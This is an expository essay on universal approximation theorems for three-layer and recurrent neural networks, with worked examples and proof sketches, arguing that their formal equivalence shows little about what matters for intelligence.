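# Three-Layer and Recurrent Neural Networks as Universal Approximators, and What Their Equivalence Shows About Intelligence

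## The claim and the networks it compares

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many copies of a simple unit loosely modelled on a nerve cell. In a feedforward network, the connections between units contain no loops, so signals pass once from input to output. In a recurrent network, some connections form loops, so part of what the network computes at one step becomes input at the next. Brains have loops almost everywhere, and their cells are far more complicated than the units of any artificial network in common use.

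In 1989 several mathematicians proved that a feedforward network with a single layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. Later proofs showed that recurrent networks can similarly approximate systems that change over time. These results are called universal approximation theorems. Some people conclude from them that if two such different designs can do all the same things, then neither the brain's loops nor the complexity of its cells can be what makes it intelligent.

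### One unit, then a layer of them

A nerve cell takes in signals through many contacts, called synapses, and sends a single stream of electrical pulses out. Kriegeskorte and Golan (2019), in *Neural network models and deep learning*, a primer for biologists, trace the artificial unit to a guess that early theorists made from this anatomy: perhaps each cell sorts its incoming patterns into those worth a pulse and those not. The artificial unit keeps that idea and drops most of the biology. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed curve, the activation function $f$:

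$$\text{output} = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Two activation functions are very common. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, maps any total $z$ to a number between 0 and 1. For example, a unit with inputs 1 and 2, weights 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 1 has a total of 0.5 − 2 + 1 = −0.5, so it outputs 0 with ReLU and about 0.38 with the sigmoid.

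The weights are also a simplification. An artificial unit can have positive weights to some of its neighbours and negative weights to others, whereas a real neuron, according to Dale's law, has the same chemical action at all its synapses.

A three-layer network sends its inputs to a row of such units, the hidden layer, and then adds up their outputs with a second set of weights:

$$y = V f(Wx + b)$$

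Here $x$ is the list of inputs, $W$ is a table of weights with one row for each hidden unit, $b$ lists the biases, and $V$ holds the weights of the output layer. The curve $f$ acts on each hidden unit separately, and it must not be a straight line. If $f(z) = z$, for example, the formula reduces to $V(Wx+b) = (VW)x + Vb$, which is another weighted sum plus a constant, so the hidden layer adds nothing.

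The smallest task that needs a hidden layer is probably "exclusive or": output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A single unit that switches on above some threshold cannot do this. It has to stay off when both inputs are 0, so each weight must be positive and large enough to switch it on alone, and then the two together switch it on as well. Two hidden ReLU units are enough. Both add up the inputs, and the second has a bias of −1:

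$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad b=\begin{pmatrix}0\\-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad V=\begin{pmatrix}1&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

For the input (1, 0), the hidden units output 1 and 0, and the network gives 1. For (1, 1), they output 2 and 1, and the network gives 2 − 2 = 0. For (0, 0), both hidden units output 0, and the network gives 0.

### Adding a loop

A recurrent network receives its input one step at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state $h$, from each step to the next:

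$$h[t] = f(A\,h[t-1] + B\,x[t] + c)$$

*Approximation Bounds for Recurrent Neural Networks with Application to Regression* (Jiao, Wang and Yan, 2024) uses this form with ReLU as $f$ and a starting state of zero. The weights $B$ act on the current input, the loop weights $A$ act on the previous state, and $c$ is the bias. All three stay the same at every step. The output is $y[t] = V h[t]$, where $V$ is a final set of weights. If every entry of $A$ were zero, each step would be an ordinary three-layer network whose output depends only on the current input.

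The network for exclusive or turns into a recurrent one with very little work. Suppose the input is a stream of bits and the task is to report, at every step, whether the number of 1s so far is odd. The answer at each step is the exclusive or of the new bit and the previous answer. So the previous answer has to come back as an input, and the loop can supply it:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&-2\\1&-2\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad c=\begin{pmatrix}0\\-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad V=\begin{pmatrix}1&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

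Each row of $A$ is a copy of $V$, which is how the old answer gets rebuilt from the old state. On the stream 1, 0, 1, 1 the network goes through these values:

| Step | Input bit | Previous answer | Hidden state | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | (2, 1) | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |

The input bit is 1 at steps 1, 3 and 4, but the answer at step 3 differs from the other two, so the answer can't be a function of the current input alone. A dynamical system is a rule that gives the next state of something from its present state and any input. *Reservoir Computing* (2025) states the usual contrast, that feedforward networks approximate functions while recurrent networks approximate dynamical systems.

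Unrolling, or unfolding, removes the loop by copying the hidden layer once per time step, so that each copy passes its state to the next copy instead of back to itself. The four steps above become a feedforward network with four hidden layers, all with the same weights, and one bit of the stream enters at each layer. Kriegeskorte and Golan add that the feedforward network must have as many layers as the recurrent network has steps to run.

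### Why one network has three names

Researchers disagree on how to count a network's layers. Reed and Marks (1999), in *MLP Representational Capabilities*, a textbook chapter on feedforward networks, describe two conventions. Some people count every row of nodes, so a network with one hidden layer has three layers: inputs, hidden units and outputs. Others leave out the inputs, which compute nothing, and call the same network two-layer. Reed and Marks lean towards the second convention, partly because it matches the number of sets of weights ($W$ and $V$ above). *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the mathematics, counts only the hidden layer and calls the same network "1-layer" or "shallow". *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026), a tutorial, still uses the older name, stating one of the 1989 theorems for "a three-layer network".

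Layer counts can mislead because some papers count the inputs as a layer and others don't. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, count them, so their "two-layer" network is the perceptron of the late 1950s, which has no hidden layer and cannot compute exclusive or. In a paper that doesn't count the inputs, a "two-layer" network has one hidden layer and can compute it. Reed and Marks suggest avoiding the confusion by stating the number of hidden layers. A three-layer network has one hidden layer when the inputs are counted.

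A network's width is the number of units in a layer, and its depth is the number of layers a signal passes through. Designers of recurrent networks often stack several recurrent layers. Jiao and colleagues count a stack of three as depth 3 however long the input sequence is, although a signal can pass through many more layers in the unrolled network.

### The argument

People seldom write out the whole argument from the theorems to the brain. Written out, with the conclusion as the fifth premise, it goes like this:

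1. Three-layer networks can approximate any continuous function.
2. Recurrent networks can approximate any dynamical system.
3. So three-layer networks and recurrent networks are equivalent.
4. Whatever a brain does when it acts intelligently is such a function or such a system.
5. So neither feedback loops nor the kind of neuron matters for intelligence.

In premise 1, "approximate" means that for any target function and any error, however small, some three-layer network with enough hidden units comes within that error of the target. Nielsen (2015), in the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, explains this result for a general audience and remarks that "even very simple network architectures can be extremely powerful". The usual source for premise 2 is a proof by Schäfer and Zimmermann (2006), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Are Universal Approximators*, which covers open dynamical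 systems, meaning systems that outside inputs can influence. Kriegeskorte and Golan present both premises together for biologists, and add that the parts of a recurrent network "could plausibly be implemented with biological neurons".

Premise 3 can be supported in two ways. The first is to derive it from premises 1 and 2, since if each family of networks can approximate everything, neither can do anything that the other cannot. The second is unrolling, which Wichmann and Geirhos use in a review of vision research. They list among the myths of their field other researchers' suggestion that deep networks fall short of human vision because they lack loops, and that some hard visual tasks require loops. They argue that any recurrent network that runs for a finite time can be unrolled into a network that computes exactly the same thing, and so "there is no task that can only be solved with recurrence".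 Jiao and colleagues use "equivalence" for their own theorem, which shows that for any recurrent network and any chosen step, a somewhat larger feedforward network gives the same output at that step. A similar conversion works in the other direction. The feedforward networks in this theorem may have many hidden layers.

People tend to leave premise 4 unstated. Recognising a face or answering a question turns some history of sensory input into an action. If a rule connects the two, that rule is either a function of the history or a system driven by it, and the theorems seem to apply. Premise 5 then makes two claims about brains. It says that their loops are unnecessary, because a network without loops could follow the same rule, and that the complexity of real neurons is unnecessary, because the networks in the theorems use only a weighted sum and a curve.

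Wichmann and Geirhos do not go as far as premise 5. They distinguish what a network computes from how it implements the computation, and they grant that loops matter a good deal for implementation, since a brain with loops needs fewer neurons and less energy.

Neuroscientists also use parts of the argument. Joukes and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent Network Dynamics; a Link between Form and Motion*, trained a network with two recurrent hidden layers to reproduce how 123 neurons in V2, an early visual area of the brain, respond to textures. The correlation between the network's responses and those of the neurons averaged 0.88 on the textures used in training and 0.81 on new ones. A feedforward model built from a sum of filters fitted the training textures acceptably but failed on new ones. Joukes and colleagues did not conclude that V2 needs recurrent connections, because by the 1989 theorem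 some feedforward network must exist that does just as well, and "sufficiency is all a model can ever show". They preferred the recurrent model partly because the brain has recurrent connections. In consciousness research, proponents of the "unfolding argument" argue similarly against theories that, as *When philosophical nuance matters* explains, tie consciousness to recurrent wiring.

Discussions outside the journals tend to blur these steps. In one forum exchange, a commenter recalls that ordinary networks with perhaps four hidden layers are Turing complete, meaning they can in principle carry out any computation a computer can. After a quick search, the commenter finds a paper according to which one hidden layer is enough for universal approximation, and also learns that recurrent networks are Turing complete. The commenter concludes that feedforward networks can represent any computable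 function from their input to their output, but not from the whole history of past inputs. The exchange includes the caution that none of this concerns how large the network would have to be or how much training data it would need.

### Four questions in one

That caution involves three separate questions, and the argument about brains depends on a fourth. Hutter's lecture slides, *Universality of Neural Networks*, similarly distinguish whether a large enough network can approximate a function at all, how well a network of a given size can approximate it, and which functions a network can learn. The stream of bits shows how much the answers to these questions can differ.

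The expressive power of a family of networks is the range of functions it can represent. Both three-layer and recurrent networks can compute whether a stream of four bits contains an odd number of 1s. A three-layer network that receives all four bits at once can do this with four hidden ReLU units that each add up all the bits. Their biases are 0, −1, −2 and −3, and their output weights are 1, −2, 2 and −2.

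The three-layer construction needs one more hidden unit for every bit added to the stream, so a hundred bits take a hundred units. The recurrent network still has only two units, but it takes a hundred steps. A better-designed three-layer network might need fewer units, but a proof only that some network exists doesn't establish how many are required.

The weights in the networks above were worked out backwards from the answer rather than learned. Training normally starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error on a batch of examples. It might not arrive at weights like these after a reasonable number of examples, and even if it did so on streams of four bits, the result might not work on streams of forty. Joukes and colleagues note that although the theorem guarantees that a solution exists, no algorithm is guaranteed to find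 it.

The last question is what counts as intelligence. On four-bit streams the two networks are input-output equivalent, meaning that they give the same outputs for the same inputs, although one receives all the bits at once and the other keeps a running answer. Someone who thinks intelligence consists entirely in producing the right outputs will see no important difference between them, but someone who thinks it also depends on how a system reaches those outputs, or how readily it can learn a new task, may see a large one. A theorem about approximation cannot be used to establish which view is right.

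## What is proved about three-layer networks

The first premise, that three-layer networks can approximate any continuous function, leaves out several conditions. The full theorem starts from a set $K$ of possible inputs, which must be closed and bounded (mathematicians say "compact"). A typical choice is all lists of $n$ numbers from 0 to 1, with 0 and 1 included. For every continuous function $g$ on $K$ and every error $\varepsilon>0$, there are a width $N$ and a set of weights and biases for which the network

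$$G(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{N} v_j\, f(w_j\cdot x+b_j)$$

satisfies $|G(x)-g(x)|<\varepsilon$ at every point $x$ of $K$. This is the earlier formula $y=Vf(Wx+b)$ written out as a sum, with one term for each hidden unit.

The width is chosen after the target and the allowed error, so it can depend on both. With sigmoid or ReLU units, no single width is enough for every target and every error. The error bound holds at every point of $K$, not just on average.

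### The 1989 proofs and the 1993 condition

Journals received three proofs within six months of each other in 1988 and published them in 1989. Funahashi's *On the Approximate Realization of Continuous Mappings by Neural Networks* (1989) starts from a formula that uses infinitely many hidden units and replaces it with a finite sum. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White's *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* (1989) allows activation functions with jumps. Cybenko's *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (1989) gives a short proof by contradiction.

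Cybenko's proof assumes that the networks can't get close to some continuous function. Standard theorems of analysis then imply that positive and negative weight, not all of it zero, can be spread over the points of $K$ so that every possible hidden unit averages out to zero. Cybenko shows that this is impossible for sigmoidal units, so the networks can get close to every continuous function, but the proof doesn't show how to construct a network that does so.

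Hornik (1991) relaxed the requirements on the activation function. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) then found the exact condition, which is that the function is not a polynomial, in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*.

| Work | Year | Activation functions covered |
|---|---|---|
| Funahashi | 1989 | Continuous, bounded and increasing |
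| Hornik and colleagues | 1989 | Any that rise from 0 to 1 without ever falling, with or without jumps |
| Cybenko | 1989 | Continuous, tending to 0 on the far left and 1 on the far right |
| Hornik | 1991 | Continuous, bounded and not constant |
| Leshno and colleagues | 1993 | Any continuous function except a polynomial, and many with jumps |

ReLU is unbounded, so it meets only the 1993 condition directly. (The difference of two ReLU units is a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 and stays there, which is enough to bring ReLU networks under the 1989 theorem of Hornik and colleagues as well.)

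A three-layer network with a polynomial activation function is not a universal approximator. If $f(z)=z^2$, each hidden unit computes a quadratic function of the input, and a sum of quadratics is another quadratic. Every quadratic differs from $x^3$ by at least 0.25 somewhere between −1 and 1, so adding hidden units cannot bring the maximum error below 0.25.

The other half of the proof shows that anything else works. For a smooth activation function, Leshno and colleagues take differences between units with slightly different weights. Here is a case with three sigmoid units:

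$$G(x)=-1100\,f(1+0.1x)+2200\,f(1)-1100\,f(1-0.1x)$$

This network stays within 0.002 of $x^2$ for every $x$ from −1 to 1. It works because the sigmoid is slightly curved around 1, and the large output weights magnify the curvature. Differences of more units give $x^3$, $x^4$ and so on, and therefore any polynomial. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded interval, so the networks can too. If the activation function is itself a polynomial, the differences eventually become zero, so the method can't produce higher powers. For activation functions with corners or jumps, Leshno and colleagues first smooth them by adding up many slightly shifted copies.

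The biases are also necessary. Without them, a network of sine units can only produce functions that change sign when $x$ does, so it cannot approximate the cosine.

### Building a network from bumps

Nielsen's textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* gives a visual proof for networks with a single input. The proof relies on a sigmoid with a very large weight being almost a step function. A hidden unit with such a weight $w$ and bias $-ws$ outputs nearly 0 to the left of the point $s$ and nearly 1 to the right. For example, a weight of 1,000 and a bias of −200 put the step at 0.2.

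Two such units make a bump. If one steps up at 0.2 with output weight $h$ and the other steps up at 0.4 with output weight $-h$, their weighted sum is about 0 before 0.2, about $h$ between 0.2 and 0.4, and about 0 after 0.4. We can approximate a curve by cutting the interval from 0 to 1 into small cells and putting a bump on each, as high as the curve is at the middle of the cell. Nielsen compares the result to a lookup table.

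If the slope of the curve stays between -1 and 1, dividing the interval into 50 cells of width 0.02 keeps the error to at most 0.01, because no point is more than 0.01 from the middle of its cell. For $g(x)=x^2/2$, the bump on the cell from 0.60 to 0.62 has a height of 0.186, while the curve rises from 0.180 to 0.192. Fifty bumps take 100 hidden units at two each, but neighbouring bumps share an edge, so a single unit can handle each edge and 51 are enough. An error of 0.001 would take ten times as many cells.

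Real sigmoids rise gradually, unlike perfect steps. With a weight of 1,000, the climb from 1% to 99% takes up about 0.009, almost half a cell. Nielsen calls these stretches "windows of failure" and corrects for them by adding together many scaled-down copies of the approximation, each shifted a little, so that any point falls in the window of at most one copy. When bumps are laid edge to edge, the error in these windows is small. As one bump falls, the next rises by a matching amount, so the output near their shared edge is a blend of the two heights. Both heights are within 0.01 of the curve at that edge, so the blend is too, apart from a small remainder that shrinks as the weight grows. The outermost steps have no neighbours, so they should sit slightly outside the interval.

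Two inputs are harder. A bump along $x$ plus a bump along $y$ gives a cross, with height $2h$ in the middle and $h$ along the arms. Nielsen removes the arms with a threshold between $h$ and $2h$, but the threshold needs a second hidden layer. Leshno and colleagues manage with one. They use the fact that sums of one-variable curves, each applied to some weighted sum of the inputs, can approximate any continuous function of several inputs. The product of two inputs is a simple example:

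$$xy=\tfrac14(x+y)^2-\tfrac14(x-y)^2$$

Each square depends only on a weighted sum, either $x+y$ or $x-y$, so bumps can approximate it like any other curve in one variable. Hidden units already compute weighted sums of their inputs, so a single hidden layer is enough for both squares.

### What the theorem leaves open

The inputs must be bounded because every sigmoid unit levels off far enough from zero. Any finite sum of these units therefore becomes nearly constant, while $x^2$ keeps growing and $\sin x$ keeps oscillating. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, approximation over the whole of space is usually too strong a requirement without conditions on how functions grow or decay. The set of inputs must be closed for a similar reason. The function $1/x$ is continuous on the numbers above 0 and up to 1, but it grows without limit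 near 0, and no sigmoid network can approximate it there.

The theorem guarantees nothing outside $K$. The bump network for $x^2/2$ is accurate to 0.01 between 0 and 1, but at $x=2$ it outputs roughly 0 instead of 2. Another network could match it everywhere on $K$ and give a completely different output at $x=2$.

The number of inputs is also fixed, so the four-bit network from the previous section cannot accept a fifth bit. This probably matters more than boundedness for the argument about brains. Sense organs respond only within a limited range, so it is reasonable to treat their signals as bounded, but a person's history of experience keeps getting longer.

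Continuity is a fairly mild restriction. Suppose the target is 0 below $x=0.5$ and 1 above it, as in a two-class sorting task. The output of a sigmoid network cannot jump, so it must pass through intermediate values near 0.5, and somewhere it is wrong by about a half. Cybenko proved that a network can match such a function everywhere except on a region as small as one likes, although the theorem doesn't specify where that region lies. If the task is to recognise the points of one closed region, some network correctly classifies every point inside it and every point outside it that is at least a chosen distance away.

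Hornik and colleagues further showed that networks can approximate practically any function, continuous or not, if large errors are acceptable on a set of inputs with a small total probability. They also showed that $n$ hidden units are enough to produce any desired outputs exactly for $n$ different inputs.

A three-layer network usually can't match a target function exactly on a whole interval. Funahashi points out that a network of ordinary sigmoids computes a very smooth function, so it can never equal a function with a corner, such as $|x-0.5|$. Getting a closer approximation means changing to another network, usually a wider one. The theorem is therefore about the whole family of three-layer networks, and it doesn't give the error of any particular network or of the best network with a thousand units.

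The theorem also includes no method for finding the weights, as Joukes and colleagues noted. Even in the bump construction, setting the heights requires already knowing the target's value at the middle of every cell. Cybenko wrote that the 1989 paper "focused only on existence" and suspected that most problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms". Hornik and colleagues were more confident, arguing that if a network fails in an application, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or a target that the inputs do not fully determine. That is correct, but the theorem does not address the first two problems.

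### Two common misreadings

Ismailov (2024), in *Addressing common misinterpretations of KART and UAT in neural network literature*, corrects mistakes that have spread through many papers. KART, the Kolmogorov–Arnold representation theorem, dates from 1957 and often appears beside the universal approximation theorem (UAT). It concerns functions of two or more inputs, each between 0 and 1. Every continuous function of this kind equals, exactly,

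$$g(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_{q=1}^{2n+1}\Phi_q\Big(\sum_{p=1}^{n}\varphi_{q,p}(x_p)\Big)$$

where all the $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are continuous functions of one variable. The $\varphi$ are the same for every target, but the $\Phi$ depend on the target. Writers often state the theorem for all functions of several variables, or for continuous functions on any bounded region. Ismailov points out that the original covers only continuous functions on closed, bounded sets. The broader statements happen to be true, but they follow from much more recent theorems.

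Even when stated correctly, KART is a poor basis for claims about ordinary networks. As Hornik and colleagues objected in 1989, it needs a new outer function for each target, whereas network builders choose the activation function in advance and adjust only the weights.

With one input and the right activation function, a single hidden unit can approximate any continuous function to within any error, so it is also a misreading to think that a smaller error always requires more hidden units. Ismailov builds such an activation function from the polynomials with rational coefficients, which can be arranged in an endless list. For any continuous curve, some polynomial on the list comes as close as desired. The activation function follows the first polynomial on one stretch of the axis, the second further along, and so on, with smooth joins between them. The hidden unit then needs only the right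 bias to shift it to the stretch that approximates the target. Leshno and colleagues had already remarked in 1993 that one unit could be enough.

With two or more inputs, no fixed number of units in one hidden layer is enough to approximate every continuous function to any accuracy, whichever continuous activation function they use. Ismailov shows that with two hidden layers, a total of $3d+2$ units can be enough to do this for $d$ inputs, which is 32 units for ten inputs.

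These results do not make ordinary networks any smaller. In their review *Expressivity of Deep Neural Networks*, Gühring, Raslan and Kutyniok (2020) call an earlier activation function of this kind "pathological", meaning unusable in practice, and note that networks of a fixed size are not universal with ReLU, tanh (a rescaled sigmoid) or several other common choices. So the usual warning that a network may need to be very large is right for the networks people use, though not for every network that can be defined. The special functions also show that the kind of unit can greatly affect how many units a network needs, even when both kinds are universal. The fifth premise, that the kind of neuron doesn't matter, leaves this out.

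### Polynomials are universal too

Many families of functions besides neural networks are universal approximators. By the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which generalises Weierstrass's result, a family of continuous functions on a closed, bounded set is universal if adding, multiplying or rescaling its members always gives another member, if it contains the constant functions, and if for any two different points some member takes different values at them. Polynomials meet these conditions, and *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives them as an example of a universal approximator. Cybenko notes that sums of sines and cosines and sums of exponentials are also universal. For functions of one input, a long enough table of values joined by straight lines works too.

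This is consistent with the result that polynomial activation functions fail. A better approximation may need a polynomial of higher degree, and the family of all polynomials includes every degree, but a three-layer network with a polynomial activation function cannot exceed that function's degree.

Hornik and colleagues took their theorem as evidence that the successes of neural networks were "not just flukes" but reflected a general ability to approximate. The theorem does rule out the worry that networks can only handle some narrow class of functions. But polynomials have the same general ability, so that ability can't explain why networks would succeed at a task where polynomials fail. *From Approximation to Emergence* presents the resources an approximation requires as the question for the rest of the theory. These can be absurdly large. For example, a general cubic polynomial in a million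 pixel values has about $1.7\times10^{17}$ coefficients.

Premise 1 is therefore true once the conditions are put back, but it supports much less than it seems to. If two families count as equivalent for this argument whenever both can approximate every continuous function, then three-layer networks are equivalent to polynomials, and by the same reasoning it makes no difference to intelligence whether a system has neurons at all. A defender of the argument could accept this, because some enormous polynomial may give the same responses as a person over a limited range of inputs. But the existence of such a polynomial gives no reason to think that a brain could do without its loops, or its complicated cells, and still be of a feasible size and able to learn.

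## What is proved about recurrent networks

The second premise is that recurrent networks can approximate any dynamical system. From a given starting state, a dynamical system passes through a succession of states called a trajectory. A network approximates the system if it stays close to the trajectory at every step, even though errors from each step carry over into the next.

Bishop (2022), in *Universal Time-Uniform Trajectory Approximation for Random Dynamical Systems with Recurrent Neural Networks*, calls matching the rule for a single step "map approximation" and staying close over many steps "trajectory approximation". In one of Bishop's examples, each step multiplies the state's distance from a fixed value by a number $\alpha$ and adds a random input. A network copies this rule and receives the same inputs, but makes a small error $\delta$ at every step. After $t$ steps the gap between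 the two is

$$\delta\,(1+\alpha+\alpha^2+\dots+\alpha^{t-1})$$

With $\alpha=0.99$, the gap never exceeds $100\,\delta$. With $\alpha=1$, it grows steadily and reaches $10{,}000\,\delta$ after 10,000 steps. With $\alpha=1.001$, it reaches about 22 million $\delta$ in the same number of steps. The network is equally accurate over a single step in all three cases.

### A three-layer network inside the loop

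Funahashi and Nakamura (1992), in *Neural Networks, Approximation Theory, and Dynamical Systems*, an early version of their better-known 1993 paper, treat systems whose state $s$, a list of $n$ numbers, changes continuously according to a smooth rule $ds/dt=F(s)$. For any closed, bounded set of starting states, any finite time $T$ and any error $\varepsilon>0$, there is a recurrent network with $n$ output units and enough hidden units whose outputs, if the network starts in the right state, stay within $\varepsilon$ of the system's trajectory at every moment from 0 to $T$. The theorem covers only systems without inputs.

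In *Some Recent Results on Computing With "Neural Nets"*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) sketch a proof for networks with inputs, in both continuous and discrete time. Schäfer and Zimmermann's proof in *Recurrent Neural Networks Are Universal Approximators* also allows inputs and is for discrete time.

All these proofs use the same idea, which is easiest to follow in discrete time. Suppose the system's state follows the rule $s[t]=g(s[t-1],x[t])$, where $x[t]$ is the current input.

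1. The rule $g$ is a continuous function, so on a bounded region some three-layer network approximates it: $g(s,x)\approx V f(Ps+Qx+c)$. Here $P$ holds the weights on the state and $Q$ those on the input.
2. The network's output has to come back as the next state. If $h[t]$ lists the outputs of the hidden units, the state is approximately $V h[t]$, so we can put $V h[t-1]$ in place of the old state:

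$$h[t]=f(PV\,h[t-1]+Q\,x[t]+c)$$

3. This is the formula for a recurrent network, with loop weights $A=PV$ and input weights $B=Q$. It remains to show that a small enough error in step 1 stays small over the whole period.

The network that tracked whether a stream of bits had an odd number of 1s works this way. Its $P$ is a column of two 1s, its $V$ is $(1,-2)$, and their product $PV$ is the table of loop weights.

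In continuous time, the units also leak, so their states decay towards zero without input. Funahashi and Nakamura make this leak slow enough to ignore. The matrix of weights between their hidden units is again a product of the two weight matrices in a three-layer network.

The network may need far more units than the system has state variables, so Siegelmann and Sontag's definition of simulation includes two translations, one from the system's starting state to the network's starting state and one from the network's state back to the system's.

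*Synthesis of recurrent neural networks for dynamical system simulation* (Trischler and D'Eleuterio, 2015) turns the proof into a training method. The method trains a three-layer network to reproduce $F$ at sampled points, then multiplies its weight tables together to get a recurrent network. This avoids training through the loop, but it requires knowing $F$ well enough to sample it.

So premise 2 depends on premise 1. Recurrent networks can follow dynamical systems because three-layer networks can compute a single step, and other universal approximators would work just as well for that step. A polynomial that approximates $g$ closely enough, with its output fed back as the next state, also follows the system for a finite time. Siegelmann and Sontag compare recurrent networks to bilinear systems, in which the state and the input can multiply each other. Control theorists had proposed bilinear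 systems as universal models in the 1970s.

### How the error grows

The third step of the proof depends on how strongly the system amplifies small differences. A rule $F$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if the rates of change at any two states a distance $d$ apart differ by at most $Ld$. Suppose the network's rule is within $e$ of $F$ everywhere in the region. Then the gap between the two trajectories can grow for two reasons: the rules differ by up to $e$, and they now act on different states, which adds up to $Ld$. A gap that starts at zero and grows at a rate of at most $Ld+e$ satisfies

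$$d(T)\le\frac{e}{L}\big(\exp(LT)-1\big)$$

For $L=1$, the bound increases very quickly with $T$:

| Time $T$ | Bound on the error when $e=0.001$ | Value of $e$ that keeps the bound at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0017 | 0.0058 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.000068 |
| 10 | 22 | 0.00000045 |
| 20 | 485,000 | 0.00000000002 |

The theorem still holds for $T=20$, or any other finite time, because we choose the network after choosing $T$. A longer time requires a more accurate three-layer network inside the loop, which usually means a wider one. The theorem doesn't provide one network that works for all times, and for some systems no such network exists. If $ds/dt=s$, for example, the state grows without limit from any positive starting value, whereas Funahashi and Nakamura show that the states of their sigmoid networks stay within fixed bounds.

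The region has to be bounded because the three-layer theorem applies only to bounded sets of inputs, and the state is one of the inputs. The network's trajectory must stay in the region too, or its next step could be completely wrong. Funahashi and Nakamura therefore approximate $F$ on a slightly larger region and keep the total error too small for the network to leave it. Siegelmann and Sontag comment that the approximations hold only on bounded regions and for finite time, "so that many interesting dynamical characteristics are not reflected".

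The bound is a worst case. The systems $ds/dt=s$ and $ds/dt=-s$ both have Lipschitz constant $L=1$, which limits how fast differences can change but doesn't determine whether they grow or shrink. If the network's rule is too high by 0.001, the error in the first system is exactly the bound, but in the second it never reaches 0.001, because the system keeps shrinking any difference. Trischler and D'Eleuterio report that their networks do much better in practice than a bound of this kind would suggest.

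More running time can help even when the goal is a single output. *Recurrent neural networks approximate continuous functions* (Abadie, Hutter and Bölcskei, 2026) proves that for each continuous function on the interval from −1 to 1, there is one recurrent network with fixed weights that approximates it as closely as desired if run for long enough.

### Chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, differences grow roughly exponentially, although the system stays in a bounded region. If they grow at a rate of 1 per unit of time, an error of 0.001 in the rule produces a gap of about 1 after 7 units of time. A network a thousand times more accurate reaches the same gap after about 14 units, and each further thousandfold improvement adds only about 7 more.

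The finite-time theorem covers chaotic systems, but a network that approximates one will usually end up on a completely different trajectory. For this reason, Ságodi and Park (2026) exclude chaotic systems from their theorems in *Universal Approximation Theorems for Dynamical Systems with Infinite-Time Horizon Guarantees*. They suggest judging models of such systems by other measures, such as whether the model visits the same set of states as the system and whether its trajectories separate at the same rates. Similarly, a climate model can predict June's average rainfall without predicting the weather on any particular day.

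*Dynamical approximation by recurrent neural networks* (Garzon and Botelho, 1999) shows that recurrent networks can approximate given exact trajectories of any continuous system over unlimited steps. This result fails when random noise, such as rounding error, affects the network's own trajectories. Networks can still approximate many systems despite such noise, including some chaotic ones, but Garzon and Botelho do not determine exactly which systems.

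### Conditions for unlimited time

One way to get a guarantee that holds for all time is to assume that the system forgets its past. A system has fading memory if two input histories that are close in the recent past give close outputs now, however much they differed long ago. For example, if a system's output is its current input plus half its previous output, and the inputs lie between −1 and 1, the inputs from ten or more steps ago together contribute less than 0.002 to the current output.

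*Echo state networks are universal* (Grigoryeva and Ortega, 2018) proves that echo state networks can approximate any step-by-step system with fading memory and bounded inputs. The error can be kept below any chosen limit at every time step, even if the inputs go back forever. An echo state network is a recurrent network whose loop weights are usually random, so that training adjusts only the output weights. *A Brief Survey on the Approximation Theory for Sequence Modelling* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2023) explains that the theorem establishes that suitable weights, including loop weights, exist for each target. The theorem does not show that random loop weights would be good enough. *Fading memory echo state networks are universal* (2020) adds that the approximating networks can themselves have fading memory.

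Jiang and colleagues also describe why fading memory helps. Inputs older than some number of steps barely affect the output, so ignoring them leaves a function of a fixed number of bounded inputs, which a feedforward network can approximate. A feedforward network that always receives the latest inputs would therefore also be enough, and *Stable Recurrent Models* proves a similar result for stable recurrent networks. So the fading-memory assumption that makes recurrent networks reliable for all time also makes their loops unnecessary, at least for producing the right outputs.

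Fading memory isn't a necessary condition. Whether a stream has had an odd number of 1s depends on every bit, so changing the first bit changes every later answer. The two-unit network from the first section still gives the right answer forever, but only because its weights are exact. If the weight from the first hidden unit to itself is 0.99 instead of 1, a stored answer of 1 shrinks by 1% at each step of a run of 0s and is below one half after 69 steps.

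A related condition is stability. *Universal Approximation of Input-Output Maps and Dynamical Systems by Neural Network Architectures* (Hanson, 2020) gives a full proof of the result that Hanson and Maxim Raginsky published as *Universal Simulation of Stable Dynamical Systems by Recurrent Neural Nets* (2020). The result applies to continuous-time systems with bounded inputs whose trajectories stay in a bounded region. Its main assumption is that trajectories from different starting states approach one another under the same inputs, quickly enough that the total effect of a small disturbance over all later time is finite. Fading like $1/(1+t)^2$ is fast enough, but fading like $1/(1+t)$ is not.

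Under these conditions a recurrent network can stay within any chosen error for all time. Old errors shrink as the network adds new ones, so the total error levels off. For example, if disturbances shrink exponentially at a rate of 0.1, an error of 0.001 in the rule causes a gap of at most $0.001/0.1=0.01$, however long the system runs. Siegelmann and Sontag expected assumptions like this to give such guarantees, but doubted that they would be very useful, because engineers often want a model of an unstable system in order to stabilise it.

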